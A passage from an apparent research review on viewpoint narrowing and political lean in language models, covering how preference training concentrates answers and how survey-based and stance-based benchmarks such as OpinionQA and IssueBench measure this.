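Developers usually pool all the raters' choices into a single reward, which can reflect only which answer does better on average, even when raters disagree. Suppose the raters are a random sample of the town, and each prefers the answer closer to their own view. If one answer defends the current voting age and another argues for lowering it, 70% of raters will choose the first. Under Bradley–Terry, the standard statistical model for such comparisons, the gap between the two rewards is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.5, a model that defended the current age in 70% of its answers before this training would do so in 93% afterward.

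Pooling raters' preferences can favour a view other than the most common one. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, when raters have different criteria, pooling amounts to a Borda count, an election method that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it on each voter's ballot. Suppose 45% of a town's residents prefer A, 30% prefer B and 25% prefer C. If B is a compromise that supporters of A and C both rank second, it would win the Borda count. Training would then concentrate the model on a view that only 30% of residents hold.

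These examples assume that raters reward agreement with their own opinions. If raters mostly judge accuracy, clarity and tone, the effect on viewpoints could be much smaller.

Raters might also favour common views without caring about the issue at all. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

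r = r_true + α log π_base

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Substituting this into the solution for π raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If the three answers are equally good and α equals β, the power is 2, and 70/20/10 becomes 91/7/2. That is exactly the effect of a temperature of 0.5, except that training has built it into the model.

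To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did.

The result supports a preference for typical text, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. Clear writing may also be more predictable, so the preference may partly be for clarity. The estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so one can't simply insert 0.57 to predict how much a model's output will narrow. Typical wording also doesn't imply a typical opinion, since someone can defend an unusual position in conventional prose.

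To counter this, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. In creative writing this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a plain request, which suggests that post-training preserves much of the base model's variety but makes it hard to elicit. The gain may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare the method with asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for them all, and 78% with the original version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt.

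### Climate answers before and after post-training

Peter and colleagues studied which ideas disappear, using eight families of open models: two generations each of Gemma and Qwen, plus Apertus, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo 3. They took a base model of roughly 8 billion parameters from each family, along with its post-trained version and a larger post-trained model. They wrote 64 variants of a prompt asking for one sentence, such as one describing "the best concrete solution to resolve the climate crisis", and sampled each 50 times. GPT-5 mini extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers grouped these into 48 topics, partly by hand. A manual check found nearly nine in ten terms in the right topic.

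The extracted terms were most varied in the base models. To see which topics had gained or lost, the researchers fitted a separate model for each topic:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ · (post-trained) + b₂ · (large post-trained) + family + prompt

Here p is the chance that an answer mentions the topic. The "family" and "prompt" terms adjust for differences between model families and prompt wordings in how often answers mention a topic. After this adjustment, b₁ and b₂ are the average changes relative to the base models, in log-odds.

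Renewable energy had one of the largest increases, with a b₂ of 3.8, which multiplies the odds of a mention by about 45. If base models mentioned renewable energy in 10% of answers, the large post-trained models would mention it in 83%, about eight times as often. Peter and colleagues describe a mention as almost 45 times more likely, which mistakes a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities.

Post-training made models less likely to mention alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches such as collective action. The odds of mentioning nuclear energy fell to about a seventh of their former level. The researchers also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, low-cost models in use in early 2026. These rarely mentioned political or economic change, but they brought up nuclear power and carbon pricing much more than the older post-trained models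 did, so a topic that post-training suppresses in one generation of models can return in the next.

A second test, on poverty and homelessness, compared the base models with the large post-trained ones. Universal basic income and retraining came up more in the post-trained models' answers, while landlord reform and pension reform came up less. The average distance between the embeddings of the extracted terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

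The prompts may account for some of these shifts. Base models continued a sentence that began "If I had to describe", which invites a personal opinion, while post-trained models received an instruction. OLMo 3's post-trained version also recommended "a reinforced concrete structure", apparently because it interpreted "concrete" in the prompt as the building material. Neither problem easily explains why political solutions in particular became rarer.

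Peter and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they had the low-cost models list 15 ideas and make them bolder before answering the original question. Renewable energy then appeared in fewer answers, but alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches stayed close to zero, and clean transport became rarer. Second, they used ClimateGPT, a 2024 model specialised in climate questions. Its mix of topics was the closest to the base models', although it too had favoured and neglected topics. The researchers conclude that pluralism requires specialised models, but one model is weak evidence for this, especially as it also differs from the others in age and training.

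### Differences between simulated people

Peter and colleagues compared whole post-training processes. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of preference training, because most of their comparison models had already been trained on example answers. They tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families.

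Researchers had each model simulate many different people, either by giving it personas or by raising the temperature. In one task, each simulated person named the colour they associated with a word, twice. If answers differ more between two people than between one person's two attempts, the population contains individuals with distinct associations. Human participants scored 15.82 on this measure. No model reached that score, and preference training lowered the models' scores by 0.5 on average.

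The other task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Among people, the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. The estimates for most models were much lower, and these models showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Preference training reduced the probability by another 0.08.

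Both reductions were statistically clear but small, and the Gemma models were an exception in some conditions. So most of the gap between these models and people existed before preference training. The tasks measure associations and concepts, which are only indirectly related to views on public issues.

### Does post-training remove anything useful?

Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that the apparent loss of diversity is mostly an improvement. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five samples per question. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers resembled one another more than the base model's did, but they were also longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37. They presented both sides more often than the base model's answers, most of which took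 one side.

They then looked for content in the base answers that was missing from the chat answers. GPT-4 rated most answers containing such content as unhelpful. On this account, post-training removes poor answers and merges the useful ones into a single longer answer. The base model could also produce answers similar to the chat model's if its prompt included a few examples and some hints about content, so post-training hadn't given the chat model a new range of ideas.

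This is good evidence that answers can vary less without giving the reader fewer viewpoints. But GPT-4 is itself post-trained, so its judgments may give too little weight to whatever post-training tends to remove. The label "both" also doesn't distinguish answers that cover two positions from answers that cover more. An essay on the voting age that weighs A against C would be labeled "both" even if it never mentioned B.

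The format of the answers may explain why Lake et al. and Peter et al. reached such different conclusions. A one-sentence answer has to leave out most of the viewpoints that would fit in a 412-word answer, and if the model picks the same viewpoint every time, the others never appear.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about quality more directly in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counting only outputs that were both distinct and good enough. On 108 open-ended programming tasks, preference-trained models produced a larger number of distinct working programs than base models did, even though their working programs were more alike. Suppose 20 of a base model's 100 programs work and all 20 are different, while 80 of the trained model's 100 programs work and 40 of those are different. The trained model has produced twice as many distinct working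 programs, but with more repetition. Preference-trained models also did better on stories, where a judge model scored the quality.

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of post-training, using 15 tasks and 16 answers per prompt. The table shows the share of the base model's diversity that remained, measured by the distance between the embeddings of its answers.

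| Version of Olmo 3 | After example answers (%) | After DPO (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93 |

Think learned from examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage, then learned from a broader set of examples, and it regained some of the lost variety before DPO removed much of it. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for things a program can check, such as correct mathematics. It kept nearly all of its variety despite having no KL penalty, probably because its rewards had little to do with style or opinion. It was also much less accurate than the other two on school mathematics.

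For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could separate the diversity lost by removing errors from the diversity lost among correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on tasks that required following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% in one set of programming problems and under 10% in another. The argument of Lake and colleagues therefore holds for only some tasks.

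This method can't settle the case of contested questions, because they have no answer key. The Think model lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics. Its answers still often contradicted one another, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions came from different stances or from incoherence. Embedding distance can fall because answers share a style, even if they disagree.

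### Corpus or post-training?

The evidence about the corpus mainly concerns slant. Waight and colleagues showed that training text can change a model's leaning. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 2's leaning matched its corpus about equally closely at every stage of training, so post-training apparently didn't reverse it.

The stronger evidence suggests that post-training causes the narrowing. A base model and its post-trained version share a pretraining corpus, so that corpus alone can't explain the difference between them. In all the main comparisons here, from Llama 2 to Olmo 3, post-trained models produced less varied outputs than their base models. It is unclear how much of the lost variety was in viewpoints, because most of these studies measured wording, topics or embeddings. Most of the models were also small and open, since the leading companies don't release their base models.

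The choice of post-training data matters a great deal, as the difference between Think and Instruct shows, and so does the training method. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's summaries had a semantic diversity of 0.46 after the model learned from examples. Preference training then reduced this to 0.41 with the KTO method and 0.21 with PPO.

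Further training can undo the narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small post-trained models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models each gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people did. With enough survey data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. These were short survey answers, and the same models may not write more varied essays.

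The amount of bias that post-training adds depends on how skewed the corpus is, and vice versa, so neither causes a fixed share of the total. Suppose a public splits 55/45 on some question, and post-training squares and rescales the base model's probabilities, as typicality bias would if α equalled β. With a representative corpus, the model would end up at about 60/40, five points off. With a corpus skewed to 70/30 but no sharpening, it would be 15 points off. With both, it would end up at about 84/16, which is 29 points off, well above the 20-point sum of the separate errors.

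## Comparing model answers with opinion surveys

Opinion surveys show how many people hold the views that a model leaves out, which differences in wording, topics or embeddings don't show. Pollsters have already asked thousands of people the same question and counted the answers, so researchers can ask a model that question and compare its answers with the public's.

### From a question to a score

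Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out the procedure that most later studies follow or modify:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice survey question, with the options labelled A, B, C and so on.
2. Read off the probability that the model assigns to each label as its next token.
3. Discard all other tokens, set aside any "refuse to answer" option, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.
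4. Measure the distance between these probabilities and the respondents' shares, then average over many questions.

If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, researchers can estimate them by sampling.

Suppose 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all", while a model always picks "a great deal". The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. Here 30% of people have to move one option, 20% two options and 10% three options, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. The alignment score is 1 minus the distance divided by its largest possible value, which is 3 on a four-point scale. This gives a score of about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

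The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

In the example, M is 70/15/10/5. The sums are 0.28 for the people and 0.51 for the model, and the divergence is their average, about 0.40 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no answers in common.

Only the Wasserstein distance depends on the order of the options. If people had answered 40/10/20/30 instead, the divergence would still be 0.40 bits, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 1.4 because more people would be far from the model's answer. The two measures can rank models differently, as this table for the original 40/30/20/10 split shows.

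| Model's answers | Wasserstein distance | Alignment score | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Always the second option | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Always the fourth option | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

The even spread of answers scores best on every measure, although a model could produce it by picking at random. A score therefore means little without the score of random answers for comparison.

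An alignment score also doesn't show whether a model's answers are too narrow. In the town that splits 70/20/10 on the voting age, a model that always chose A would score 0.80, but so would a model that split 45/30/25, whose answers are more varied than the residents'. Researchers need a separate measure of spread to detect single-viewpoint bias. A common one is entropy, which is zero if every answer is the same and highest if all options are equally common.

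### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built their dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 Pew Research Center polls. The dataset contains 1,498 questions and the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The answers of all 60 groups were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

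OpenAI's post-trained models did worse than its base models. The table gives alignment scores for one of each.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

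The post-trained model was closest to liberals and furthest from conservatives, but it was further from every group, including liberals, than the base model was. Even so, people often cite this study as evidence that post-training moves models to the left.

On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%, including approval of Joe Biden. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common answers, the model's answers resembled the exaggerated versions for liberals and moderates. A test that recorded only the model's top answer would have rated it a good representative of Democrats, even though Democrats' answers vary far more than the model's did. The model's lean varied by topic, and on religion its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

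The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They named the group in an earlier survey answer, in a short self-description or in an instruction to pretend to be a member, and for each question they counted whichever method worked best. Even with this generous scoring, most models improved only modestly, and the models still represented some groups better than others.

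### The same test on newer models

Base models still match the spread of public opinion better than post-trained ones. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3 on 59 Pew questions about the economy. A judge model assigned each of 100 free-text answers per question to one of the survey's four options. Converted to OpinionQA's scale, the base models' scores were 0.85 to 0.86 and the post-trained models' scores were 0.77 to 0.81. Answers spread evenly across the four options would have scored 0.81.

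This happened even though the researchers raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 and, in the test of general opinion, told them to reflect the full range of American views. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the base models continued an interview transcript instead of following an instruction, and the judge couldn't use about a fifth of the base models' answers.

Steering can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In the same study, differences between simulated groups were twice as large as the real ones in post-trained models, but only about 70% as large in base models. A model can exaggerate the difference between Democrats and Republicans and still show too little disagreement within each party.

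Models from late 2026 also give concentrated answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol and five other models answer eight two-option Korean policy questions as 640 different citizens. GPT-6-sol's citizens all took the same side of a question about work and family on which real Koreans split 61/39. Each model's answers differed from the public's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. With the original survey's options, two of GPT-6-sol's citizens of the same sex, age, education and region chose an identical pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. The mismatch also appeared in a test with American citizens and Pew data.

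The leftward lean has also persisted, at least compared with American voters. For *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, updated 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 43 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. Every model they placed on the voters' scale was on the Democratic side. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. But when the models voted on bills from Congress, most landed between the two parties, so how far left they seem depends on which people they are compared with.

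Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three base models with their post-trained versions. The base models were mostly near the political centre, and the post-trained ones were close to strong Democrats. This is compatible with the steady correlation that Ceron and colleagues found between OLMo 2 and its corpus, because that correlation didn't measure how far the model leaned. However, a base model that answered "support" to almost everything would also land near the centre if the survey mixed liberal and conservative proposals. Aldahoul and colleagues checked for a preference for the first option by reversing the options, but this wouldn't reveal a preference for the word "support".

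A controlled experiment shows how post-training could strengthen a model's lean towards one viewpoint. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on OpinionQA answers, varying the proportion that came from each of two opposed groups. In all five training sequences they tested, the models favoured the larger group by more than the training data did. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

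Missing answers have become a bigger problem. In OpinionQA, models rarely refused to answer, with refusal rates as low as 1% to 2%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of prompts that described a person, and failed more often when the person seemed conservative. A score based only on the remaining answers could misstate the model's leaning.

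### Do models respond to the question or the layout?

The most serious objection to the original procedure is that the probabilities may depend little on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model's answers, however, had a similar spread on both questions. All the models also favoured whichever answer was labelled A, small models most strongly. Listing "female" before "male" could therefore make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population.

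To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the options many times and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then split almost evenly across the options on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were closest to the American public's, but only 6 of its 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even split.

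Random answers can look like sympathy for a particular group. In the voting-age example, a model that chose at random would have an alignment score of 0.85 with the younger residents (50/30/20) and 0.55 with the older ones (90/10/0), because the younger residents' answers are more evenly split.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA's polls. Base models had seemed closest to moderates among the ideological groups and to people with low incomes among the income groups, and in each case that group's answers are the most evenly spread. All the models had seemed to represent people over 65 poorly, whose answers are the least evenly spread of any age group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that demographic groups rank in a similar order for every reward model it tested. The reward models might share a bias, but differences in how evenly the groups' answers are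 spread could also produce a common ranking.

This objection weakens claims about which group a base model represents. It does less to weaken the finding that post-trained models concentrate on one answer, because random choice would spread answers across the options. Santurkar and colleagues had also repeated their analysis with reordered options and reported that the results held.

Larger and newer models are less sensitive to the order of the options. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the options, only the smallest of their 43 models changed its answers substantially. Order can still matter when a model has no clear preference. In a study by Jang and colleagues, GPT-6-sol without a persona chose one of two housing policies 49% of the time, close to the Korean public's 53%. But the researchers had set the temperature to 0 and randomised the order of the options, so the model was probably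 choosing by position.

### Forced choices and free text

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how language models respond to the Political Compass Test when they don't have to make such a choice. The test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given it to language models, 10 had instructed the models to pick an option.

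Without an instruction to choose, all ten models tested often failed to pick an answer, and four never picked one. The researchers read 100 of the responses that made no choice. Only 6% were refusals, while 63% gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore turned many two-sided answers into one-sided ones, which is a serious flaw in a test for single-viewpoint bias.

They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to express an opinion in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual position on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23. Every reversal went from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text. This suggests that the format shifts answers in a consistent direction, so averaging over more questions wouldn't remove the error. Replacing "opinion" with "view" or a similar term also produced contradictory multiple-choice answers on 23 statements for GPT-3.5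 and 14 for Mistral, although both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass.

The free-text prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the answers don't show what the models would write without that instruction. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match how people use models. IssueBench later took this approach with its writing requests.

Free-text answers aren't a neutral standard either. *Framing the Narrative* tested ten models in 2026 and found that changing the terminology affected multiple-choice answers more than free-text answers in nine of them, while changing the question's premise affected free-text answers more in eight.

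### Stating a distribution or reproducing it

A model may be able to describe how public opinion is divided even when its own answers don't reflect that division. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first asked models to simulate a biased coin and told them the probability of heads. The models' next-token probabilities were far from the probability they had been given. The models came much closer to it when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

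The researchers then had models answer as various groups, using questions from OpinionQA, its international counterpart GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey about books. The errors in the table are total variation distances, the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the group's.

| How the model gave its answer | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
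| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Even spread, for comparison | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Next-token probabilities, the method used for OpinionQA, did worse than spreading probability evenly across the answers. Some of the extra error in the sequences comes from their being short, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and using ordinary software to draw answers from them.

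The percentages that models state have become more accurate since. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average error of 0.142, about half the error of an even spread across the options. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) confirms that the gap between the methods remains. Across 964 questions, simulated people who had to pick an option often gave the same answer and never chose many of the others.

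Results also depend on how divided people are. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) scored 45 models on how well they predicted the distribution of answers in 20 sets of human responses. Predicting an even spread across the possible answers would score 0, and a perfect match would score 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Post-training improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided.

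Asking a model what percentage of people hold each view tests its knowledge of public opinion. A model could correctly estimate that a country is split 55/45 on the euro and still write every essay in favour of joining. The relevant evidence for single-viewpoint bias is therefore the views expressed in the model's own answers, even though this makes the model look worse.

### What a survey score can still show

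Defenders of survey tests argue that critics overstate how unstable models' answers are. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, wrote roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B gave fairly similar answers across different wordings of a question and across multiple-choice and free-text formats. The models were at least as consistent as the study's human participants.

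However, the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, where single-viewpoint bias matters most. Base models had the best consistency scores, but they may not have had stable opinions. The measure compares probabilities, so a model that always gave every option the same probability would get a perfect score.

Aldahoul and colleagues provide stronger support from newer models. They reworded the instruction that told models to answer as a voter, then removed it. In both cases, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These averages cover the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every wording.

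Fixed options also have practical arguments in their favor. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends them because free text would be too expensive for a study with millions of responses, and because different questionnaires show the same direction of political lean. Meister and colleagues add that free text has its own problems, including refusals and errors by the judge model.

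These replies support using surveys to compare models under the same conditions, but not treating one score as a fixed property of a model. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tried eight ways of obtaining answers from ten open models and found significant differences in how well the results matched people's answers. The choice of distance measure also matters. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) found only a weak correlation between two common measures.

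The best-supported finding is that post-trained models' answers are too concentrated. It appears in next-token probabilities, chosen options and free text, and in models from text-davinci-003 to GPT-6-sol. There is also good evidence that models lean left on American policy questions, but a forced answer doesn't show how often a model would take that side in an essay. Claims that a model represents a particular group need the most caution, because testing them requires shuffling the answer options and comparing the model's answers with random ones.

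Surveys record positions but seldom the reasons for them, which are also part of a viewpoint. A model could therefore get a perfect score by matching the town's 70/20/10 split while always giving the same argument for each position.

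## Measuring the stance of texts that models write

Stance tests examine the essays, speeches and posts that a model writes, because a survey can't show what the model would argue in them. Researchers put an issue into many writing requests, and a judge model labels each resulting text as for, against or neutral on the issue. If 900 of 1,000 texts favour letting 16-year-olds vote, although the researchers never asked for support, the model has a default stance on that issue.

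### How IssueBench works

Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots.

1. Simple filters and GPT-4 narrowed these to 32,100 messages about political issues. Software grouped similar messages, and the researchers took one issue from each of the 212 usable groups.
2. They gave each issue a neutral framing ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad").
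3. Four annotators turned requests for writing help into templates. They replaced the issue with a blank and deleted anything that favoured a side, but kept the rest, including the spelling. A request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. This produced 3,916 different templates.

Combining the 212 issues, 3 framings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates in their own tests and collected five texts per prompt, so each model wrote 5,000 texts on each issue in each framing.

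Deleting the partisan words lets researchers control the framing, but it also makes the requests less typical. The user who wanted the poem, for example, had already picked a side. A model's default stance matters most when users haven't picked a side, and IssueBench doesn't measure how often that happens.

The labels form a five-point scale: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, and only con. "Mostly" means the text briefly mentions the other side. Refusals have a separate label. To choose a judge, two researchers labelled 500 texts by hand, disagreeing on only 14, and compared the labels from 13 models with their own. (A later version of the paper compares 15 models, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which reuses the test to study how information about the user changes a model's answers.) The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, had a macro-F1 score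 of 0.77, or 0.88 when the researchers merged "only" with "mostly". It almost never labelled a pro text as con, so its labels are more reliable for which side a text takes than for how one-sided the text is.

### What the 2024 models wrote

Röttger and colleagues say a model has a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue get the same label. All eight models they tested in November 2024 had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on the most issues, 180 of 212.

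| Most common label for GPT-4o-mini | Issues |
|---|---|
| Only pro | 12 |
| Mostly pro | 55 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 69 |
| Mostly con | 20 |
| Only con | 24 |
| No label reached half | 32 |

The typical text took a side on 111 issues. At least 86 of these remain after excluding the 25 issues that concern crimes or hateful ideologies. GPT-4o-mini still briefly mentioned the other side on most of the issues it favoured.

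The counting rule can miss a strong lean. If 45% of the texts on an issue were "only pro" and 45% were "mostly pro", neither label would reach half, and the issue would fall in the last row even though 90% of the texts supported it. The count also depends on the distinction the judge handles worst.

Models usually took the side they were asked to take. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour on 167 issues with the positive framing and against on 197 with the negative one. The rate for the least steerable models was about 58%. Some of the failures are desirable, since few people would want a model to praise domestic violence.

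The default stance still affected these texts. Across issues, the more often GPT-4o-mini wrote "only pro" texts in response to neutral requests, the less often it wrote "only con" texts when asked to be negative (a correlation of −0.65). It also typically mentioned the other side on 77 positively framed issues and 86 negatively framed ones. Röttger and colleagues count this hedging as a distortion of the user's request. They are right by the standard of steerable pluralism, but the hedging also exposes readers to more viewpoints.

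All eight models had similar defaults. The researchers compared each pair's mix of labels using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and even the least similar pair averaged only 0.02. A divergence that small can still reflect a noticeable difference. For example, it would be about 0.02 if one model wrote in favour 60% of the time and another 75%, with all other texts against. The clearest exceptions concerned China. Qwen 2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often wrote neutrally about China's internet restrictions, while the other models wrote negatively.

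### Closer to Democrats, on 20 issues

To compare the models with voters, Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith.com, a website where volunteers answer yes-or-no questions about policy. Twenty of its questions matched issues in IssueBench. They scored each voter group and each model from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

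On ten issues the models' scores were more extreme than those of either party's voters. A model can get an extreme score by taking the same side in every text, even if the opinions it expresses are mild. If 60% of Democrats support a policy and 40% oppose it, they score 0.2, while a model that mildly supports it in every text scores 1. Surveys also found this narrowing of opinion.

Voters had to answer yes or no, but a model can write a neutral essay, which complicates the comparison. Democrats are almost evenly split on the death penalty, with a score of −0.04. A model that wrote only neutral essays would score 0 and appear to represent them almost perfectly, even though none of its essays would take either side. The 20 issues may also be unrepresentative, and visitors to a political website aren't a random sample of voters.

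### The Swedish election test

IssueBench's results are two years old, and a September 2026 test by Bruinsma and colleagues suggests that some no longer hold. The team took 107 policy proposals from Swedish voting advice websites, combined them with 77 templates and three framings, and gave the resulting 24,717 prompts to six current models. One label reached a majority on 46% to 79% of the proposals, depending on the model, compared with 74% to 85% in IssueBench. The models also differed more from one another than those in IssueBench did. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, but ChatGPT was neutral more often, and Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

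No model's texts mostly opposed any proposal under the neutral framing, whereas GPT-4o-mini's texts had opposed 44 of IssueBench's issues. The choice of issues explains much of this difference, because voting advice websites don't include questions about racism or murder. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The two tests differ in language, issues and models, so the changes can't be attributed to better training alone.

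Prompts can also push a model towards a side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats prompt construction as a possible source of error and has people label the stance that each prompt suggests. A tester could use these labels to distinguish a model with its own leaning from one that follows the user's.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test called Paired Prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, for example an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. There are 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three things:

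- even-handedness, meaning that both sides get equally detailed and well-supported help
- opposing perspectives, meaning that the answer acknowledges counterarguments
- refusals

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged counterarguments most often, in 46% of its answers.

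Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 repeat part of it. The two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether such answers count as helpful.

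The ranking also doesn't compare the models under the same conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, and Claude's told it to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts.

A model could pass this test and still have a strong default stance. For example, the hypothetical advocate from the discussion of pluralism argues for whichever position the user names, and for A when the user names none. It would get a perfect score for even-handedness because every prompt in a pair already takes a side. Two-sided pairs also leave out people with intermediate views, such as residents who want 16-year-olds to vote only in local elections.

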